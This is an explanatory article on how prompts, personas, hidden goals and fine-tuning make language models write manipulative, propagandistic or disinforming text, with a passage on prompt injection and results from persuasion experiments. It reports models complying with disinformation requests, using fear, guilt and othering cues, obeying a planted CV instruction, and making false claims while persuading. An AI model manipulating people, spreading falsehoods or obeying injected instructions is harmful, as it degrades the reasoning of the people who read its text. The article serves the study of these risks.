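# Prompting language models to write manipulatively: phishing, propaganda and bulk text

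## What is a manipulative style, and why is the prompt an attack surface?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it is good at predicting how passages in a vast collection of human writing continue. That collection includes legal letters, sermons, sales copy, ransom notes and party newspapers, so the model can imitate any of them, and a user can choose which with a few words of instruction. Most people use this ability for ordinary tasks, such as making a complaint firmer or a eulogy warmer, but a fraudster can also use it to write like a bank, or a propagandist to write like an angry neighbour.

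A *prompt* is the text a model responds to. Software first splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describing a model as "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so the prompt sets the reply's tone in the same way it sets the topic. For example, a prompt written like a solicitor's letter makes a solicitor's wording more likely throughout the reply.

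A program that only continued text would make a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train the model further, on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. A business that builds a product on the model adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the person chatting usually never sees. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, system prompts generally specify the model's tone and intended purposes. Further training also teaches *refusal*, which means declining a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and Anthropic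 uses the document itself in training. Such training makes some continuations much less likely, but it does not usually remove the model's ability to write them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has based its tests of manipulation on definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which drew them from philosophy and psychology. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates them for use in experiments.

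*Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. It differs from coercion in that the person could, at least in theory, resist. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and works only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation doesn't require deception. For example, a daughter can make her father feel guilty until he lends her the car without telling him anything untrue.

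Definitions of human manipulation usually require intent. El-Sayed and colleagues leave it out of their definition of a manipulative *output*, which is text likely both to convince someone by such means and to degrade that person's decision-making. A tester therefore doesn't have to decide whether a program can intend anything. When someone has told the model to manipulate, the intent is that person's.

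El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two kinds of persuasion are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They also accept that relevant feelings belong in sound deliberation, so an appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer both frightens the patient and gives them a reason to quit. The warning would become manipulative if the doctor exaggerated the danger, which a reader can't tell from the wording without knowing how large the danger is.

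The same framework separates two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the harm manipulation does to a person's autonomy, regardless of the outcome. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion does no process harm on this account, but it can still cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows honest advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Conversely, a man whose wife invents a story to frighten him into a needed dental appointment suffers process harm, even though his teeth are better for it.

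Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm. This fits successful attempts better than failed ones, because an email deleted unread has not bypassed anyone's reasoning. The stronger argument for counting attempts is practical, since testers can observe what a model writes before the model is released, while outcomes depend on the people who later read it. The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, and its Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

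### Eight manipulative cues

A *manipulative cue* is an identifiable device in a text that marks an attempt at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues list eight. The definitions below are shortened from theirs, and the examples are everyday ones.

| Cue | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | Tempts someone with a reward that the speaker cannot ensure and that will probably never come | A trainer guarantees a new client a marathon medal by spring |
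| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a decision by stressing a short deadline or a small supply | A furniture shop hangs out the same "last day" banner every week |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by holding back | "After all I did for you, you can't spare one Sunday?" |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines confidence in the people and institutions that inform someone | "Your friends only tell you what you want to hear" |
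| Doubt in one's perception | Attacks someone's memory, judgement or abilities | "I never said that. You always mix things up" |
| Othering and maligning | Sets "us" against a "them" with bad qualities, or blames "them" unfairly | A homeowner blames "the renters" for all the litter in the street |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes someone to match the norms of a group | "Everyone else in the office has chipped in" |
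| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | "Miss one check-up and you'll lose your teeth" |

Akbulut and colleagues consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and selected the eight cues they judged most important for tracking threats to a person's capacity to deliberate. Their list omits flattery, false authority, cherry-picked facts and misrepresentation of identity, which the longer inventory of El-Sayed and colleagues includes. A fraudulent message that relies entirely on posing as someone's bank may therefore contain none of the eight cues, and someone counting cues could rate it as harmless.

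Recognising a cue also takes judgement, because people disagree about the less clear cases. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model label cues and checked its labels against people's. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples annotated by outside experts, but fell to 57.3% against two human labellers on a set chosen to be rich in borderline cases.

*Propensity*, how often a model's responses contain manipulative cues, is a proxy for process harm. *Efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or actions change after reading or talking to the model, is a proxy for outcome harm, though it also includes changes produced by good arguments. The experimenters gave the model a hidden goal in the system prompt and either instructed it to pursue that goal using named cues (*explicit steering*) or did not tell it to manipulate (*non-explicit steering*). In conversations about public policy, Google's Gemini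 3 Pro used at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Across the study, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

### Style and content

A manipulative style is a way of putting things that carries such cues, whatever the facts underneath. Take a harmless fact, that a public library will close for two weeks from Monday. A notice might put it like this:

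> The library will close for repairs on Monday and reopen two weeks later.

Or like this:

> Don't be the parent with no bedtime story to read. On Monday the library locks its doors for two whole weeks, and then it will be too late to borrow anything.

Both versions give the date and length of the closure correctly, but the second adds an appeal to guilt and presses the reader to hurry when there is little need. Much smaller changes can also have an effect. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of medical treatments, which people may judge differently when they hear the survival rate instead of the mortality rate, although both figures give the same information.

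Now suppose the library is not closing. The first notice is then false, though still calm. If its writer meant to mislead, it is deceptive and therefore manipulative, even though it contains none of the eight cues. Style and content therefore need separate checks. A fact-checker would pass the second notice if the library were closing, and a search for cues would pass the first even if the library were staying open. An *AI-text detector*, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, can't replace either check, because people and machines can both write either notice.

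### Phishing, propaganda and influence operations

*Phishing* means sending messages that impersonate a trusted party to get a click, a password or money. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person". Phishing thus depends on a false claim of identity, and the writer may also add urgency or fear. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to one recipient with facts about that person. The engineering association IEEE contrasts it with bulk phishing, in which attackers send mass email that imitates banks, delivery services or technology platforms. Experimenters commonly score both by *click rate*, the share of recipients who click a message's link.

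Propaganda depends far more on style. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) define it, following Jowett and O'Donnell, as "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in the propagandist's interest. They look for it through rhetorical techniques such as name-calling, loaded language, flag-waving, exaggeration and appeals to fear, several of which overlap with the eight cues. They also explain that propaganda is harder to catch than misinformation, which a checker can compare with known facts, because propaganda may select true facts and slant them.

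An *influence operation* is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. A slanted poster that a ministry prints under its own name is propaganda, but it isn't an influence operation because the source is open. The text in an influence operation can be free of manipulative cues, as when a hundred fake accounts post sober, accurate articles and mislead readers only about who is speaking. Text is also only one part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report of February 2026, describes actors who typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

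### Who controls the prompt

NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as "the set of points on the boundary of a system" where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For a language model, the prompt is the most exposed of these points, because anyone who can put words into it can affect the output without breaking into anything.

Several parties may be able to give a model instructions in a single conversation. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. In OpenAI's scheme, text from other sources, such as a web page the model has opened, should have no authority by default. But the model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*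 (2025) warns that developers are imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". *Prompt injection* attacks exploit this by planting instructions in material that a model will read.

| Who controls the prompt | What they might do | Whom it harms | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Ask for fraudulent messages or propaganda | People outside the conversation who receive the text | The company running the model, if it monitors requests; recipients, who see only the finished text |
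| The business that deploys the model | Write a system prompt that has an assistant push a product through guilt or false urgency | The user | The business's own staff; the model's developer, if it has access to the system prompt; the user, from the replies alone |
| A third party whose text the model reads | Hide an instruction in a web page, email or document | The user or business that relies on the answer | Someone who inspects the original document or the model's logs |

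The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a third-party case in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and a recruiter's model obeys it instead of assessing the applicant. This harms rival candidates as well as the recruiter. The Google DeepMind experiment belongs in the table's middle row because the researchers put the hidden goal in the system prompt and the participants saw only the conversation. Ordinary users are in much the same position. OpenAI notes that they may not know a business's instructions exist and may have different goals from the business.

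One person can also fill more than one row. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Its user also writes the system prompt, and no company sees the requests. The recipient of the text may therefore be the first person able to notice a problem.

Style is, by design, one of the least protected parts of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can override, mostly cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction, while tone and style give way even to hints from the context. A writing assistant that resisted changes of tone would be of little use. But the *Model Spec* also says that OpenAI will not allow the use of its models for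 manipulation, targeted or at scale, and a request for a tone seldom shows whether the text is meant to manipulate. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or later use of the text. A dental surgery and a fraudster may both ask for a short, pressing reminder in the surgery's name, and the prompt may not show which of them is asking.

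## How much can a prompt change the style of what a model writes?

A short instruction can make a model that writes neutral news reports write propaganda instead. A prompt can also change the style without mentioning it, by giving the model a goal or a character to play. The apparent size of the change depends on the model and on how researchers measure it.

### Why a plain instruction is usually enough

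A register is the way of writing that suits a setting, such as a court judgment or a note to a neighbour. Models learn many registers from their training text, but users of early models had to write an opening in the register they wanted. Training on conversations teaches a model to treat a description of a text as a request for that text, so users can now just ask for a parish notice in the voice of a town crier.

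*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) summarises one explanation from Marks and colleagues. In this account, a persona is a consistent set of tendencies across responses, such as agreeing with the user or expressing uncertainty. A model can express many personas, and the developer's later training selects and refines one, the helpful assistant. A system prompt can still bring out another by describing it. If this is right, an instruction to write like a demagogue makes an existing pattern more likely rather than teaching the model a new one.

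A prompt can change more than a model's wording. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Polignano and colleagues varied only the system prompt of an Italian language model. Some prompts described a neutral assistant and others a role, such as a pirate or a political figure. The model's answers changed markedly, as did its style of reasoning and even its accuracy in mathematics.

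Refusal training often hasn't stopped models from writing in a harmful style. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, published in 2025, reports that models broadly complied with plain requests, so elaborate prompts designed to overcome refusals were not crucial. It also describes an older test by Spitale and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-3 met 80 of 102 requests for disinformation, compared with 99 of 101 requests for accurate information.

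Experimenters have varied several things in the prompt. A shopkeeper who wants a sign for a coat sale, for example, could name a technique, such as stressing how few coats are left. They could state only the goal, selling the coats by Saturday, and leave the means to the model. They could assign a persona, such as a market trader. They could also change the emotional tone of the request by asking politely or rudely, which need not affect the tone of the sign.

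### Naming the cues, or giving only a goal

The Google DeepMind experiment compared prompts that named manipulative cues (explicit steering) with prompts that gave only a hidden goal (non-explicit steering). The non-explicit system prompt also told the model, Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025), not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. About 2,400 people in Britain, the United States and India each discussed a public policy, such as high-speed rail or police use of facial recognition, with the model for at least five exchanges.

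Akbulut and colleagues calculated propensity by dividing the number of responses that contained at least one of the eight cues by the number of all responses in that condition. Suppose that a model with the hidden goal of winning support for a footbridge gives these five invented replies:

| Reply | Cues |
|---|---|
| "The bridge would cut the walk to the station from 25 minutes to 10." | None |
| "Everyone else on your street has signed. The only people against it are selfish drivers." | Social conformity pressure; othering and maligning |
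| "The council puts the cost at £2 million." | None |
| "If they don't build it, somebody is going to drown in that river." | Appeal to fear |
| "Most of the objections concern the view from the park." | None |

Two of the five replies contain a cue, so the propensity is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The researchers also calculated a rate for each cue. Each of the three cues appears in one of the five replies, so each rate is 20%. These rates add up to 60% rather than 40% because the second reply contains two cues. The overall rate counts a reply once however many cues it contains, so it measures only how often a model's replies include any cue.

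Gemini 3 Pro used cues in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering, which names the cues, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so naming them made such responses about 3.4 times as common. The most frequent cues in both conditions were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

These rates are per response, and a person in a conversation reads several. If cues occurred at random, someone who read five responses would have about a 37% chance of seeing at least one cue under non-explicit steering (1 − 0.912⁵) and about an 84% chance under explicit steering. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower these chances, while longer conversations would raise them.

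The model still had a side to argue when it produced the 8.8% rate. The control group read information cards instead of chatting, so the main experiment didn't measure how often the model uses cues when it has no hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues partly filled this gap with simulated conversations, in which a second language model played the participant. The rate was 64.5% under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% when the model was told only to help the participant reach a decision. Giving the model a goal, without asking it to manipulate, therefore raised the rate from about 2% to 22%.

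All three simulated figures need some caution. Two of them have counterparts in the main experiment, and both are more than twice as high as the figures for real people. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They also note that they could prompt the model to act more adversarially when no person would read the output.

The researchers tested their judge, the language model that labelled the cues, on 499 responses from 271 conversations. They had collected 5,401 labels for these responses from paid online workers, plus labels from experts and their own team. The judge did poorly on the borderline examples, but that result probably understates its everyday accuracy, because an earlier version of the judge had flagged all of those examples and they included no obvious negatives.

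Akbulut and colleagues also measured agreement on a small sample with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is more stable than lay raters, but 0.15 is still very low. The gap between the two conditions is more reliable than either percentage, because the same judge scored both.

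### Asking for propaganda outright

Jose and colleagues had three models write articles from 1,000 thesis statements, using one prompt that asked outright for propaganda and another that asked for neutral news. A language model had extracted 553 of the statements from propaganda articles and 447 from other news articles. Many were mundane, such as a claim that the economy of Victoria, in Australia, depends on its start-up companies.

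They scored the results with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One classifier, trained on 844 articles, labeled whole articles as propaganda or not, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98 on test articles. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Six other classifiers each checked individual sentences for one rhetorical technique, with an average F1 of 0.82.

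| Model | Classed as propaganda when asked for propaganda | Classed as propaganda when asked for neutral news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 (Mistral AI, January 2025) | 99% | 24.5% |

One instruction was enough to put nearly all of GPT-4o's articles on the requested side of the line, whichever side that was, which shows how far a prompt could move a model of that time. But the table covers only models that complied, and several others refused the same request.

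Jose and colleagues also asked three people with expertise in propaganda to label 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the classifier's labels. The one who read all 200 disagreed with 13 of the classifier's 85 propaganda labels and found no propaganda that it had missed. Some of the neutral articles in the last column are therefore probably false alarms. The researchers did not check the other two models' articles this way.

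The models used a somewhat different mix of propaganda techniques from people. All three used loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) more than the human propagandists in the comparison. GPT-4o used flag-waving three times as often as the humans and appeals to fear four times as often. Mistral Small 3 used appeals to fear twice as often as the humans, while Llama 3.1's use of them did not differ significantly from the humans'. Llama 3.1 used name-calling about a third as often as the humans, Mistral Small 3 used it about half as often, and GPT-4o used it at roughly the human rate.

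The researchers asked the models for passion and urgency but gave the human writers no such instruction, so this comparison is limited evidence of how the models write by default. Some of the extra loaded language probably came from the prompt, and a prompt for drier propaganda might have produced different results.

The counts of techniques are also rougher than the verdicts on whole articles, because a classifier that reads one sentence at a time can't use context. If a match report mentions that fans called the goalkeeper useless, the name-calling classifier may flag the sentence even though the reporter is only quoting them. The flag-waving classifier flagged phrases such as "our state" even in a prayer for people after an earthquake, and the loaded-language classifier flagged a description of sugar prices as "languishing".

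Jose and colleagues left repetition out of their study because it runs across sentences. They trained a classifier for doubt, meaning attacks on someone's credibility, but discarded its results because it mostly flagged questions and agreed poorly with human readers. No sentence-level method can catch an article that misleads by selecting its facts, since each sentence may be calm and true. When the researchers tried to detect individual phrases instead, the F1 score was only 0.30.

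### Giving the model a character

A prompt can change how persuasive a text sounds without asking for persuasion. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They had five models from 2023 and 2024, now outdated, rewrite short texts, including news excerpts, clickbait and remarks from political debates.

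To score the rewrites, the researchers first collected 2,697 pairs, each containing an original text and a model's rewrite of it, and asked three people per pair which text used more persuasive language and by how much. The answers ran from −3 (the rewrite was much more persuasive) to +3 (the original was much more persuasive). The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict the average answer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, compared with 0.388 for predictions based on text length alone.

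All five models could make a text sound more or less persuasive on request. Human readers recognised the toned-down versions more reliably than the strengthened ones. When Pauli and colleagues used a standard helpful-assistant system prompt and asked only for a paraphrase, the models tended to tone the text down. Human readers gave Llama 3's paraphrases an average of +1.13, meaning the originals sounded more persuasive. But the researchers had chosen source texts that already contained persuasion, so there was more room to tone them down than to strengthen them.

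A persona could reverse this. When the system prompt cast Llama 3 as a journalist on a tabloid magazine, the typical paraphrase sounded more persuasive than the original, although the user still asked only for a paraphrase. As a journalist on a scientific magazine, the same model wrote much less persuasively. Among the right-wing politician personas, the more extreme ones produced more persuasive language, and only the centre-right one made the texts less persuasive on average.

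A business could cause this effect by accident. If a travel agency gives its assistant a tabloid voice because customers find it fun, the assistant may also start to oversell the hotels. The study can't show whether such text would be manipulative, because its scores cover any rhetoric meant to influence a reader, sound or unsound, and don't distinguish between rhetorical devices. The persona results also come from a single model.

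Details in the user's request can also change the style. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of requests for a persuasive message that differed only in the recipient's gender. All the models used more emotional and communal language for women and more direct, assertive language for men. So a user who wants help urging a sister and a brother to see a dentist might get two different kinds of appeal without asking for them.

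### Asking politely

Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, varied the politeness of prompts and measured false content rather than style. They gave four OpenAI models, all from 2023 or earlier, a fictional character who spreads disinformation. They then asked politely, neutrally or impolitely for that character's social media posts on subjects such as vaccines and climate change.

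The two newer models also needed a system prompt, which described either a neutral or a helpful AI assistant. Two of the researchers fact-checked all 19,800 resulting posts. They counted a post as disinformation if it contained any false or misleading claim, even if the model warned that the post was false. The table gives the share of requests that produced disinformation.

| Model and role | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
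|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, neutral role | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, helpful role | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, neutral role | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, helpful role | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a neutral role, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced disinformation more than three times as often when asked politely as when asked rudely. In a helpful role, the difference almost disappeared. For GPT-4, the differences were small and not statistically significant, since it complied nearly every time. These results give little reason to expect politeness to matter much for current models. At the time, it was more worrying that the newest model complied most.

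Even the large effects may not come from politeness itself. Vinay and colleagues used only one wording for each tone, and the impolite wording also expressed hurry. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the alternatives, asking it for a polite request that a model would probably grant and an impolite one that it probably wouldn't. The helpful role is also unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as a plain helpful assistant and in another as a helper for researchers who combat disinformation. The second description would give the model a reason to comply.

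### Persuasion that nobody requested

In the experiments described so far, the prompt gave the model a style, a goal or a character. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would try to persuade people without such a prompt. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and the test used 600 claims ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and a language model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user to accept it. The judge counted one-sided argument as an attempt, so this measure is much broader than a count of manipulative cues.

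The unmodified model attempted persuasion on 91% of harmless factual claims, 78% of controversial ones, 59% of harmless opinions, 23% of conspiracy theories and 0% of plainly harmful claims. Much of this persuasion is what a user would want, since someone who doubts a well-established fact should hear the case for it.

Chang and colleagues then left persuasion out of the prompt and changed the model itself. One method was activation steering, which is unrelated to the explicit and non-explicit steering in the DeepMind study. It adds a fixed pattern to the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to bring out a trait such as malice or flattery. The traits appeared, but persuasion attempts rose slightly for some kinds of claim and fell for others. A pattern derived from examples of persuasion did no better.

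The other method was *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. After fine-tuning on malicious replies, the model argued for 82% of the plainly harmful claims and 70% of the conspiracy theories, but only 6% of the harmless facts. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on honest arguments about harmless topics also made the model more likely to argue for conspiracy theories and harmful claims. The researchers took an existing collection of persuasive arguments, removed the 280 deceptive ones and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The share of conspiracy theories it tried to argue for rose from 23% to 59%, and the share of plainly harmful claims rose from zero to 4%.

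Chang and colleagues used one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and no human checked the judge's labels. The test also counted only arguments for a claim, so a reply that argued against a conspiracy theory scored as no attempt. This may understate how often the model tried to persuade, but it doesn't explain the rise in arguments for conspiracy theories. If the result holds for larger models, a company that fine-tunes a shopping assistant on honest sales talk could make it pushier on other subjects too, even if its system prompt doesn't mention persuasion.

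## Does a more manipulative style persuade more people?

A more manipulative style does not reliably persuade more people. In the most direct test so far, telling a model to use manipulative cues made the cues far more common but usually changed no more minds than giving it a hidden goal. Prompts that ask for facts and evidence have increased persuasion more consistently, though not with every model, and some of the claims the models make in response are false.

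These findings come from measuring people's beliefs or actions, not from asking whether a text seems persuasive. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Online workers compared these replies with human ones that had changed the poster's mind. In 83% of cases they judged the model's reply more likely to do so, although no poster had read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how well it persuades.

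### Named cues against a hidden goal

The Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro measured efficacy in three exercises, on public policy, investment and health supplements. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. In each exercise, about a third of the participants talked to a model under explicit steering and a third to a model under non-explicit steering. The rest were the control group and turned over cards with short arguments on them. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compares a chatbot with slanted written arguments. For example, the cards promoting a risky investment fund listed three points in its favour and three against the safer fund.

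Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. For those who were neutral or already leaned the way the model or cards were pushing, the researchers checked whether the belief had strengthened, meaning it had moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. For those who leaned the other way, the researchers checked whether the belief had flipped to the other side of 50. Participants could then sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and could give up part of a small bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

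Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the investment exercise, 316 people strengthened their belief under explicit steering and 328 didn't, so the odds were 316 ÷ 328, or about 0.96. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 didn't, so the odds were about 0.20. Dividing the first unrounded figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards strengthened belief equally often.

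The share of people who changed was about 2.9 times as high with the chatbot (49%, compared with 17%), although the odds ratio was 4.76. Odds ratios look larger than the ratio of the percentages when an outcome is common, so the table below gives percentages, calculated from the study's counts. The last column shows whether the two steering conditions differed by more than chance would readily explain.

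| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards | Significant difference between the two kinds of steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | No |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | No |
| Investment: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
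| Investment: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Investment: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | No |
| Investment: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |

Naming the cues made a significant difference to 3 of the 12 outcomes. On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Both kinds did better than the cards at changing beliefs and winning petition signatures.

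The cues may still have helped a little. Before rounding, explicit steering came out ahead of non-explicit steering on all 12 outcomes, though often by a fraction of a point. On public policy, it flipped about 3 percentage points more beliefs. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from 3 points fewer to 9 points more, so the study is better at ruling out a large benefit than a small one.

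The three exceptions are also hard to attribute to the cues, because the researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. In the health exercise, chatbots given only the hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the chatbots more repetitive and less knowledgeable in this exercise than in the others, especially under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its instructions. The explicit prompt may have helped mainly by giving it more to say. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

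Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health exercises, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tests a model only on British and American volunteers could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere.

### Do some cues work better than others?

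Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether beliefs and actions changed more often in conversations that contained a particular cue. In their corrected paper, which fixes a data-filtering error in an earlier version, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while othering and maligning, and casting doubt on a person's environment, were associated with more.

These correlations don't show that fear backfires or that blaming outsiders works, because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. A model writes each reply in response to what the person just said, so it may appeal to fear mainly when someone resists. Similarly, a dental receptionist might warn patients about tooth loss only after they have cancelled twice. Those patients will probably miss more appointments than the others, even if the warning helps.

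The topic could similarly create a misleading correlation if policies on which people change their minds easily also invite blame. The researchers didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, which makes chance findings more likely. An experiment could settle this by telling the model to use one cue, such as guilt, with randomly chosen participants and not with the others.

### Dense facts, some of them false

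*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of persuasive prompts, compared broader strategies. Across the study, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed 707 political positions with 19 models, the newest from spring 2025. The study measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people whom a model had tried to persuade and people who had no such conversation.

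The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved it the most, by 10.6 points. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

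The prompt was one of several things that affected persuasion:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of using the basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
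| Selecting the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues had the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted how far each draft would shift the person's opinion, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. They found that this raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who lacks access to a leading commercial model, or whose requests it refuses, could therefore use this method to make up much of the difference in persuasiveness.

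Across prompts, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when prompted for facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and the drop was similar for GPT-4.5.

The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary request for facts. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

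Counting the eight manipulative cues would not detect this kind of persuasion, because a calm list of statistics contains none of them, even if a third of the statistics are wrong. But it may not be rational persuasion either, since that depends on evidence that holds up under scrutiny. The conversations in the study averaged nine minutes, so 25 claims would mean a new one about every 20 seconds, which leaves little time to check any of them.

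### Elections, and newer models

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a language model could persuade voters in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans took part. Donald Trump's supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and Harris's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Trump.

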